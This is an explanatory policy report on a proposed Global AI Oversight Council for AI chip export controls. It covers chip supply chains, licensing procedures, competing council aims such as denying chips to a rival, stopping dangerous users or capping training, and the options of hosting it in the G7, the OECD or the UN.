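# An international council to set export controls on AI chips: what it would do and how it could be built

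## AI chips, export controls and the proposed council

The Global AI Oversight Council is a proposed international body that would set common rules for exporting AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggested it as one part of a system that would let governments halt very large training runs. No government has adopted the suggestion. Several governments already control AI chip exports under their own laws. The council would agree on common controls, as older international groups do for goods such as nuclear equipment and missile parts.

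### What an AI chip is

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, and much of it can be done at the same time. An AI chip specializes in doing this arithmetic very fast. It is also called an AI accelerator, or a GPU, after the graphics chips from which Nvidia's models descend. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are also AI chips. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, puts the release price of Nvidia's flagship chip at $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022. The 2022 chip, the H100, is now used as a unit of computing power. A fleet of one million "H100-equivalents" can do as many operations per second as a million H100s, whatever chips it contains.

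The finished chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the calculating. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit next to it, hold the data and feed it to the logic die through thousands of tiny wires. If the memory is slow, a fast logic die spends much of its time waiting. Slow connections between chips cause the same problem, because a large model needs many chips at once and they must keep exchanging results. Al Ramiah and colleagues name three properties as candidates for regulation: the speed of calculation, of memory and of connection.

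A short sum shows why one chip is nowhere near enough. The largest training run whose size is known, that of the model Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. An H100 performs roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second when it works with 8-bit numbers. A single H100 would therefore need

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds,

which is about 8,000 years. Companies want the job done in months. OpenAI spent 90 to 100 days training GPT-4, a figure that Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, uses as a yardstick. To fit Grok 4's arithmetic into 100 days, a company would need about 29,000 H100s running flat out. The real number is higher. With 16-bit numbers, the precision Lee assumes for GPT-4, an H100 runs at about half the speed, which doubles the count to some 58,000, and no large cluster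 runs flat out, since chips stand idle while they wait for data from one another.

Developers also use their chips for more than a single training run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (May 2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that developers use such fleets for research and for serving customers as well as for training. Because largely the same chips can train a dangerous model or answer questions about tax returns, a government that objects only to the first use has to look at how many chips a buyer wants, who the buyer is and what it plans to do with them.

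### Who makes the chips

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes how an Nvidia chip passes through several companies in several countries. Nvidia designs the chip with specialised software. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the logic die, and SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies the memory. TSMC joins logic and memory in a step called advanced packaging, and contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron build the finished chips into servers. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus onto silicon.

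The table lists the main firms at each step. Nvidia's share comes from Epoch AI, and the other shares come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain.

| Step | Main firms | Home | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia; also Google, Amazon, AMD | United States | Nvidia has over 66% of the computing power in use |
| Design software | Three firms | – | 74% among the three |
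| Making the logic die | TSMC | Taiwan | 92% of leading-edge production is in Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Largest firm has about 57% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | About 90% |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | 100% |

(Nvidia's share depends on what one counts. Epoch AI gives it about half of all AI chips sold, by number, while *Artificial Intelligence* cites analysts who put the leading supplier at about 86 per cent of the market.)

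These markets are hard to enter. A leading-edge fabrication plant costs tens of billions of dollars, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) stresses that a manufacturer also needs the know-how to get enough working chips out of each batch. The AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear industry, where export controls have a long record. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control, compared with one to three for many steps in the AI supply chain. Because there are so few manufacturers, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, judges it feasible to track every chip from the factory to the data centre.

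China is the main exception. American and allied controls have cut it off from EUV machines and TSMC's best production lines, so Huawei, its leading chip designer, increasingly relies on a separate domestic supply chain, which is still small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will ship the equivalent of 23 million. Memory is the bottleneck, and with Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling makes up some of the difference. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

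On these figures, an agreement among a few supplier governments, especially the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, would cover nearly all of the world's new AI computing power. Given the smuggling estimate, however, governments may control far fewer chips in practice than their rules cover.

### How an export control works

An export control is a national rule that requires government permission to send certain goods, software or know-how out of the country. Governments apply such rules to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, write that export controls traditionally cover a type of item regardless of the buyer, for the sake of non-proliferation and international security, whereas trade sanctions target one state or company to change its behaviour.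 They add that the two have become harder to tell apart. American restrictions on AI chips are a good example, because they have aimed at China in particular, partly to hold back its military and partly to keep the American lead in technology.

The American procedure currently matters most for chips. Suppose a company in the United States wants to sell several thousand H200s, the successor to the H100, to a cloud provider in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers dual-use controls, describes the first steps in its guidance for exporters. The company checks whether the export regulations cover the item at all, then looks for it on the Commerce Control List, the American control list, where each entry has a number and a technical description. Entries often have subparagraphs with exact specifications, and BIS tells exporters to compare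 their product with these one at a time. An exporter who is still unsure can ask BIS for an official classification. A product that fits no entry usually needs no licence. Advanced AI chips fit entry 3A090, and computers that contain them fit 4A090.

A place on the list does not settle whether a given sale needs a licence. That depends on where the item is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. For advanced AI chips, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) sets out, any of three facts is now enough:

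- The chips are going to one of roughly 45 listed countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 added five, which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) names as Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.
- The buyer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in China or another restricted country, wherever the chips themselves are going.
- The chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that rents out large amounts of computing power to such companies. This is also new since November.

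The Chinese cloud provider meets the second test, so the seller must apply. According to the National Law Review, a typical application contains the item's list number and specifications, the quantity and value, the names and owners of everyone who will receive the goods, and a statement of how the end user will use them, with contracts and data sheets attached. BIS reviews the application and often consults the State, Defense and Energy departments.

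The regulations give officials a starting point for each kind of case, and this can matter more than anything in the file. Until January 2026 the starting point for H200s bound for China was a "presumption of denial", which meant that officials would refuse an application unless the applicant could show a strong reason to approve it. On 13 January the Commerce Department changed it to "case-by-case review". The H200 stayed on the same list, but Washington was now more willing to approve its export. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists what the applicant must certify in return, including that supply in the United States is sufficient, that the customer has adequate security procedures and that a third party has tested the chips on American soil.

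European Union member states share one list of items that need export authorisation, but the authorities of the exporter's member state grant or refuse the licence. The list is Annex I of the EU's dual-use regulation, and it is based on internationally agreed controls, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

Those international agreements come from the export control regimes. A control in one country does little good if a company in another can sell the same thing to the same buyer, a problem known as backfilling. Supplier states have set up four regimes to deal with this: the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975), the Australia Group for chemical and biological materials (1985), the Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods (1996). All four are informal groups that decide by consensus and issue no licences.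 Their members agree on lists of items and guidelines for approving or refusing exports, and each member writes these into its own law. Many states outside the regimes also copy the lists. Wassenaar members also tell one another about licences they have refused, so that a buyer refused by one member cannot simply try another.

### The proposal

Eight people wrote the white paper that proposes the council, as part of a research programme called AI Safety Camp. Six are independent researchers, one is from the campaign group PauseAI and one is from the organisation Think Safe AI. They fear that AI systems could soon become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe or escape human control, and they want governments to have what they call a Compute Pause Button, a way to stop any training run above an agreed number of operations. The paper doesn't set that number, but it mentions that regulatory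 proposals use 10²⁵ operations as a trigger for closer scrutiny. Training Grok 4 took about fifty times as many.

Al Ramiah and colleagues divide the machinery into three parts. The first is technical, and consists of changes to the chips themselves, such as a counter that shuts a chip down once it has used up its allowance. The second is traceability, which includes a global registry of chips and identity checks on the customers of cloud companies. The third is regulation, meaning quotas on chip production and controls on chip exports. The council belongs to the last of these. Its whole description takes two sentences, and even the name is only an example ("such as a Global AI Oversight Council convened under the G7, OECD, or UN"). It would have four duties:

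- to set the technical thresholds above which a chip falls under control, for instance in operations per second, memory bandwidth or interconnect speed;
- to maintain the control lists of chip types that need export approval;
- to develop a classification of buyers that determines who may receive chips, and how many;
- to update all of this regularly as chips and supply chains change.

National agencies would keep the power to issue or deny licences. They would judge each application by the specifications and number of the chips, the identity and class of the buyer, and the intended use. The proposal would allow trusted buyers to purchase powerful chips in limited quantities, rather than ban sales generally. A company that broke the rules could face fines or lose its export privileges or its access to suppliers of design software and chip firmware.

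Separate checks would apply after chips were sold. Buyers would report who was using them and for what, and inspectors would visit large buyers and suspicious sites. Each chip would carry a secure identifier so that officials could check whether it had arrived where the exporter said it would. Governments would share information on refused licences and unusual requests.

Most of this resembles what the United States does already. The proposal would add a single set of definitions shared by several governments, and an agreement among them on how many chips a buyer may have. The second addition is bolder, because the Wassenaar lists specify what needs a licence and let each government decide whether to grant one. The proposal does not specify how much national officials could still decide once the council had settled who may buy and how much. If the buyer classes are advisory, a government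 could still loosen its policy on its own, as Washington did in January 2026. If they are binding, member states would be giving up a power that they have not handed to any of the four regimes.

Export controls also act only at borders. An American licence requirement does not cover chips that stay in the United States, and Epoch AI calculates that five American companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That is a serious gap in a system meant to halt the largest training runs anywhere. Controls at Taiwan's border would reach further, because nearly every advanced chip crosses it, including those bound for American data centres. If the council's rules applied to every buyer alike, Taiwan could in principle hold up a training run in the United States by refusing to export the chips. Taiwan seems unlikely to refuse the United States, though, and TSMC's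 new plants in Arizona will make Taiwan's border matter less. The proposed system would address the gap with production quotas and limits built into the chips, which would work within countries as well as between them.

They say that the export control part "draws directly from the Wassenaar Arrangement". They like its shared lists, its regular updates and the way it leaves enforcement to national governments, but they doubt that a copy would be strong enough. Wassenaar has no inspectors and cannot compel its members to do anything, and China is not a member. They argue that voluntary measures "will not suffice" for AI because governments and companies would have too much to gain by breaking them, so a chip regime modelled on Wassenaar could serve only as a first stage towards a binding and verifiable one. For the later stage they look to the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, which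 do have inspectors. They do not explain how a voluntary group would become a binding organisation with inspectors, and none of the four existing export control regimes has done so.

### What the proposal leaves open

The paper sets out what a pause would require, without assuming that the political will or the institutions are in place. A government that wanted to found the council would still find most of the practical questions unanswered.

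The largest open question is membership. For the chip registry, the authors suggest a working group that would draw on the American standards agency NIST, the EU's trade department and four chip-producing states (the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan). For production quotas, they name the same four states and the EU. For the council, they name only possible hosts, whose memberships differ widely. The G7 has seven member states and does not include Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands. The UN includes nearly every state, but not Taiwan.

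It is also unclear how the council would relate to the other bodies in the paper. The working group would define a high-performance AI chip for the registry, "national and international authorities" would define it for the quotas, and the council would define it for exports. If the definitions differed, a chip could need an export licence but not appear in the registry meant to show where it went.

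The authors count Wassenaar's dependence on consensus among its weaknesses but propose no other voting rule. They give the council no budget or secretariat. They also describe no way for a company or country to appeal if it thinks it has been put in the wrong class of buyer. Appeals would matter from the first day, because the class determines how many chips a buyer can have.

The proposal lists China's absence as a defect of Wassenaar, but does not include China among the producer states in its own scheme. It also does not specify whether China would sit on the council, be the main target of its rules, or both. China applied to join Wassenaar in the 2000s. Bromley and Maletta report that the application stalled because members worried about China's record on proliferation, and that China then lost interest.

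Governments have begun to discuss international bodies for AI, though not the proposed council. In June 2026, The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) reported that Beijing was speeding up plans for a global AI cooperation organisation open to all countries, in the same week that the G7 discussed limiting access to American models to "trusted partners". The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported that in September Singapore, the EU and 19 other countries asked UN members to explore an international institution that would set safety standards for the most advanced AI and make it possible to verify them. The United States and China did not sign the call.

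## Deciding the council's purpose and powers

The founders would have to agree on what the council is for before they could set a technical threshold, define classes of buyers or choose members. A threshold separates chips that could do a particular harm from chips that could not, so nobody can choose the number without knowing which harm it should prevent.

Governments might restrict AI chips for at least three reasons. They might want to keep advanced computing from a named rival, which is a large part of what American controls on China do. They might want to keep it from dangerous users anywhere. Or they might want to cap the scale of AI training for everyone, including their own companies. Officials often mention these aims together, and some measures serve all three, but each aim leads to a quite different council.

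Suppose a state laboratory in a rival country, a cloud company in an allied country, and a university in a non-aligned country each order 1,000 H100s. Running at full speed with 8-bit numbers, 1,000 H100s would perform 10²⁴ operations in just under six days, and would take about eight years to perform as many operations as Grok 4's training run.

### Denying chips to a rival

If the aim is to keep a rival behind, the threshold should be near the rival's best domestic chip and rise as that chip improves, because controlling a chip that the rival already makes in large numbers costs the supplier sales and achieves little. Quantity also matters. Huawei makes so few chips compared with Nvidia that foreign chips no better than Huawei's own would still add a good deal to China's total.

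The council would refuse chips to a rival country's laboratory, even for weather forecasting. It would approve an allied country's cloud company, provided that the company did not rent the chips to the rival's firms. A university would be a harder case. Its research would hardly matter because it is not a rival, and officials would mostly want to know whether the chips would stay on campus or end up in the rival country a few months later.

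A council of this kind needs few members, but they must all make the chips or chipmaking tools and regard the same country as a rival. A government whose companies sell heavily to that country may not want to treat it as a rival. The rival can't join, and it has a strong incentive to build its own supply chain as fast as possible. The controls also do nothing about dangerous models that companies train in member countries.

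Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued for something close to this at the G7 summit in Évian, France, on 17 June 2026. About a dozen technology executives had a closed-door lunch with the leaders there. According to one unnamed source in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026), Amodei urged the leaders to cooperate on trade in chips and critical components that excludes China. Quartz describes it as a request for coordinated limits on chip exports to China, which is narrower, since a trade bloc could also refuse to buy from China. Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted the United States to lead the coalition, and the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that it could.

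Five days earlier, Washington had placed Anthropic's newest models under export control, and the company had switched them off worldwide to comply. The order barred foreign nationals in general, including those from allied countries. Newsday's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron of France called it a "strictly nationalist" reaction. An ally's cloud company faces the same risk with chips as long as one supplier country alone decides who can buy them. Allied governments therefore have a reason to want a council even if they care little about the rival.

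### Keeping chips from dangerous users

A council worried about dangerous users would base its threshold on how much computing a dangerous project needs, so the threshold would not move when a rival's factories improved. Nobody knows that amount precisely, but Belfield notes that 10²⁶ operations had become a common trigger for extra scrutiny of a training run. It would take 1,000 H100s about 19 months to do that many operations, so the council might approve a single order of that size with light checks and check a buyer who placed twenty more closely.

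If the council's purpose were to prevent misuse, it could let a laboratory in a rival country have chips for work such as protein research, provided the laboratory accepted inspection. An ally's cloud company might pose more risk, because a criminal group could rent chips under a false name more easily than it could buy them. A university would probably qualify if it could prevent theft. The council would want as many members as possible, including countries that buy chips as well as those that supply them, because these checks have to be done locally.

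Judging thousands of buyers one by one takes a great deal of local knowledge, and two of the main proposals call for judging governments instead. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies or projects, for meeting common oversight standards. The design borrows from the UN agencies for aviation and shipping and from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

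Trade would depend on the certificate. Certified states would use their own laws to ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states, and could also use them to block sales of AI chips to those states. Trager and colleagues suggest that after some lead time the organisation should make this enforcement a condition of certification. Normally, each state has a reason to leave enforcement to the others. Under this condition, a state that failed to enforce the rules would risk its own certificate, so no state could safely stop enforcing them unless the others did too.

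National regulators would deal with the companies, and this should reassure governments worried about their industrial secrets. The organisation could also monitor firms directly for states that lack the staff. But the scheme covers only civilian AI, so a rival's laboratory working for the army would fall outside it, and chips sold to a certified country could presumably end up in such a laboratory.

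Belfield makes access to chips do even more of the work. He describes four institutions, each of which could build on the last:

- National rules would require companies to notify their government before the largest training runs, and later perhaps to get its approval. A company that refused oversight could not build up a large stock of advanced chips.
- An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would harmonise the national rules, monitor compliance and help to share the benefits of AI.
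- A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would bar exports of advanced chips to any state without a regime that the agency had certified. It would start with a registry of chips and move on to random audits and features built into the hardware.
- A partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs itself.

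The partnership fits poorly with the agency and the chip agreement, which would be open to any government that met the standard. The partnership would concentrate the most advanced work in one bloc and leave agreements with adversaries to its final phase. A rival government might reasonably ask what it would gain by submitting to the agency.

Certification also gives odd results. The university gets no chips if its government has not set up an approved regime, however harmless its research, while the rival's laboratory may get them if its government has. The United States would probably not agree to supply a Chinese state laboratory on those terms, and neither scheme could withhold many chips without American support, because American companies design most of them.

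### Capping training for everyone

A cap on training limits the size of a training run, regardless of who owns the chips. If the cap were 10²⁴ operations, each of the three buyers could break it within a week, so none could have the chips unless outsiders could monitor how they used them. If the cap were the size of Grok 4's run, no single order would deserve much attention. The rules would not depend on nationality, so the ally's cloud company and OpenAI would have to accept the same monitoring as the rival's laboratory.

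The council would need both the United States and China as members, because a country that stopped alone would let the other take the lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated in late 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. A joint American and Chinese pause that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years. Al Ramiah and colleagues also aim for a cap, but the council they outline would have the duties of a supplier group.

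Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, have drafted a full treaty. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern it, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks on compliance. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

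Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about a year to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the limit on chips roughly matches the limit on training. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. Members would apply export controls to countries that stayed out, selling them neither AI chips nor the equipment for making them. If that failed, members could impose sanctions and then try other ways of disrupting a forbidden project.

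Small stocks of chips would be the hardest to detect. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites reliably spot data centres that hold about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, which is more than 600 times the stock the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored. They may miss smaller sites. Finding those would depend on informers, sales records and electricity bills, and small sites leave fewer traces of every kind.

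The gap would widen, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and the authorities would have to watch clusters a hundredth of the size. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to check on the few thousand or tens of thousands of people able to do that research. Such oversight goes far beyond what an export control body could manage.

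They concede that the treaty would give up useful AI and the American lead, and would create tools that an authoritarian government could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone, and they argue that even a 10 per cent chance of that would justify a halt. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower, or who expects safety research to keep up, has much less reason to accept the drawbacks.

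The three orders would fare as follows.

| | Denying a rival | Stopping dangerous users | Capping training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the threshold | The rival's own best chips | The computing a dangerous project needs | The largest permitted run |
| Rival's laboratory | No | Yes, with inspection | Yes, at a monitored site |
| Ally's cloud company | Yes, if it does not rent to the rival | Depends on how it checks customers | Yes, at a monitored site |
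| Non-aligned university | Depends on the risk of smuggling | Probably yes; with certification, depends on its government | Yes, at a monitored site, if its government has joined |
| Members needed | A few like-minded suppliers | Many suppliers and buyers | The United States and China, then nearly everyone |

### Treaty, political arrangement or advisory body

The founders would also have to choose how much legal force to give the council. A treaty would bind governments under international law and could create an organisation with inspectors. A cap on AI training would need such a treaty, because neither Washington nor Beijing would trust the other's claims about how it was using its data centres. But even a treaty cannot make a state join or stay. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without ever joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined but later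 announced its withdrawal.

Treaties also take years. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and a conference adopted its statute in 1956. The NPT entered into force in 1970, five years after the United States put forward a first draft, and left the details of inspection to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA. The START treaty of 1991, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, followed nine years of intermittent negotiation. If the computing needed to train a given model keeps falling by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of almost 20,000 over nine years. The negotiators would have to agree on how to change the threshold, because any number in the text would be out of date by the time they signed it.

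In a political arrangement such as Wassenaar, governments promise to apply common rules through their own laws. Those laws bind companies, but a government can loosen them without breaking a treaty. Trager and colleagues' trade conditions would discourage this, because a state that did so could lose access to other members' chips and markets.

Arrangements can come together faster than treaties. CoCom, the Cold War group through which Western states restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, closed in March 1994, and the founders of Wassenaar approved its basic text in July 1996. They had CoCom's lists and licensing offices to build on. A chip council would have the American and European control lists, so two years seems a fair guess for setting it up if the members already agree on its aim. Trager and colleagues hoped that a global summit could start a process to settle the structure of their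 proposed organisation within six months, leaving the standards for later. Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take "years or decades".

An advisory body can test models, publish its findings and recommend standards, but nobody has to follow the standards. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the leaders at Évian for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", analyse capabilities and risks, and give countries a place to cooperate. According to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), his colleague Chris Lehane described a narrower forum to reporters, one for "different democratic countries" and led by the United States. Lehane suggested that agreed standards would help countries keep their access to the most advanced models. If Washington tied access to the standards, the forum could put pressure on governments even without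 formal powers.

The summit produced nothing binding on AI. The leaders adopted nine joint statements, and none of those listed in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (Macron, 2026) is devoted to AI. Macron said the leaders had agreed to build a platform where democracies would set common standards and share security information, and that ministers would finish the work in September.

France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, tried at meetings in September and October to set up a high-level G7 group that would test advanced models and share information about incidents. The United States declined to join a statement with the other six members and asked them to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which relays a Politico Europe report. An unnamed White House official called the proposal vague and worried about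 needless bureaucracy. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* (2026) reported after the October meeting that the ministers had agreed to cooperate more closely, but the resulting document was France's own summary. Le Hénanff planned to try again in December.

Canada is pursuing a different approach. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, told reporters in September he was discussing a "technology stability board" with G7 colleagues. The board would evaluate AI models before their release. Carney had suggested copying the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations.

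A declaration is easier still. On 9 November governments and seven companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, backed the *Paris Call* at a remote meeting Macron convened. The companies promised to disclose known risks and to plan ways of interrupting their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. The text, reproduced in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), also commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating advanced models.

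These bodies would deal with models and would not decide who may buy chips. An advisory body could still help a chip council by working out technical definitions that governments then copy into law, but it could not settle a dispute over whether a rival's laboratory gets 1,000 H100s.

Several proposals would start with light measures and strengthen them later. Scher and colleagues describe a staged route that begins with confidence-building measures, and Trager and colleagues would let a small group of states go first. This is probably the only realistic way to begin, but the founders would need to settle the council's aim at the start. If the group began by denying chips to China, it would give Beijing good reasons to build its own chips and to press on with its own global AI organisation. If the group then decided to seek a cap on training, it would have to ask China to let inspectors into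 its data centres.

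## Choosing a host and members

The founders' choice of host would largely settle the council's membership, because each of the three suggested hosts, the G7, the OECD and the UN, already has its own members. Taiwan is not a member of any of the three.

### The G7

The G7 is a yearly meeting of the leaders of the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada, and the EU also takes part. It has no founding treaty, headquarters or permanent staff. The presidency rotates each year, and the member holding it runs the meetings with its own officials. The leaders' statements are not legally binding. But a president or prime minister can overrule a reluctant ministry, so the G7 can start something quickly when its members agree.

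It is harder for the G7 to keep work going from one presidency to the next than to start it. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced models and a framework for reporting how they follow it. Ministers updated the framework in May 2026, but the leaders did not mention the process in their texts at Évian a month later, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A control list needs regular revision, even in years when the presidency has other priorities.

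The Netherlands is represented in the G7 only through the EU. France invited South Korea to the Évian summit as a partner country, but the next host does not have to do the same. Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and the Gulf states are not represented. The coordinated chip controls that Amodei urged on the leaders at Évian would depend mostly on governments outside the G7.

### The OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, based in Paris, has about 40 members, mostly rich market economies. Unlike the G7, it has a treaty and a permanent secretariat of more than 3,000 people. Its members can adopt decisions that bind them under international law. These decisions must be unanimous, but a member may abstain, and the decision then binds only the others. Members rarely use this power and mostly issue recommendations.

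The OECD has a good deal of expertise in AI policy. Its members adopted common principles for AI in 2019, and its secretariat tracks national AI policies, classifies AI incidents and runs the Hiroshima reporting framework for the G7. But most of its staff are economists and policy analysts, and its members coordinate their arms and dual-use controls elsewhere. A council based there would have to borrow chip engineers and licensing officers from national governments.

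China, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and the Gulf states are not members of the OECD, and joining takes years and needs every member's consent. But the OECD hosts some work that includes non-members or only some members. Taiwan takes part in a few committees, including the one on competition policy, under the name Chinese Taipei. Since 1978 some OECD members have limited the cheap loans that governments offer to foreign buyers of their exports, under a gentlemen's agreement that the OECD secretariat supports. The founders could therefore use the OECD's offices and staff and still choose the council's members themselves.

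### The United Nations

The UN has 193 member states, including China, Malaysia, Singapore and all the Gulf states. Taiwan has had no seat since 1971, when the General Assembly recognised the government in Beijing as China's only representative. The General Assembly can recommend export controls but cannot impose them. The Security Council can require every member to adopt them, but any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto the decision.

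In August 2025 the General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes the Dialogue as an informal forum where governments exchange views but do not negotiate, and notes that it received no new money from the UN's regular budget. All 193 UN member states could attend its first session, in Geneva in July 2026. Its current mandate covers only one more, in New York in May 2027. According to the panel's first report, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had about 15 per cent. The panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

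Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the Geneva session, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Most governments wanted more computing power, so they would be unlikely to vote for a body set up to ration it, at least without a promise of chips in return.

Camelli and de Mooij argue that the UN should lead, although they accept that the G7 and OECD can move faster on technical standards. They expect rules made in such small groups to reflect the power of the few countries and companies that dominate AI, and they count 118 countries that have no part in existing international AI governance initiatives. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) expect the deepest cooperation from like-minded allies, since a wider group has less common ground. They also oppose a single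 central body for AI because they think the technology changes too fast and has too many uses.

The argument for working with like-minded allies applies especially well to chips, because a handful of governments control the supply. The objection to a central body is weaker here, since the council would regulate a physical product from a few factories and could leave the rest of AI policy alone. The case for the UN is strongest for a cap on training, which would fail if large countries stayed out.

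Even a UN body could work with Taiwan. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites there under an agreement that also involves the United States, although Taiwan is not a member. But such an arrangement only lets inspectors in. Taiwan's government would also want a say in writing the council's rules if its main chip company had to follow them.

The table sets out who belongs where, with a column for Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip supply chains.

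| | Role in the chip trade | G7 | OECD | UN | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Designs most AI chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Taiwan | Makes most leading-edge chips | No | No, but joins some committees | No | Endorsed it separately |
| South Korea | Makes high-bandwidth memory | Guest in 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | Makes EUV machines | Through the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
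| Singapore | Trading and data-centre hub | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysia | Packages chips, hosts data centres | No | No | Yes | No |
| UAE and Qatar | Buyers | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Buyer | No | No | Yes | In early talks in January 2026 |
| China | Buyer, and maker of its own chips | No | No | Yes, with a veto | No |

### How small groups have widened

The founders can start without every country they will eventually need. In April 1987, after about four years of confidential talks, the seven G7 governments announced the Missile Technology Control Regime. They agreed to refuse almost all exports of missiles that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, about what a simple nuclear warhead would need, and to control the parts and equipment for making them. The seven governments were a convenient group to start with because they trusted one another and their companies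 made much of the technology, but the regime was never a G7 body.

The Missile Technology Control Regime now has 35 members. Some governments changed their policies to join. Argentina, for example, gave up its Condor ballistic missile before joining in 1993. North Korea never joined, and it sold missiles to Iran, Pakistan and others. A chip council would have less trouble with outside suppliers at first, because Huawei, the main one, cannot yet meet demand in China.

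Widening the missile regime made its controls harder to change. It works by consensus, so every new member gained the power to block later changes, and Russia, which joined in 1995, now vetoes additions to the control list. Such a group needs little administration. SIPRI notes that France serves as the missile regime's point of contact, Japan does the same for the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Australia acts as an informal secretariat for the Australia Group.

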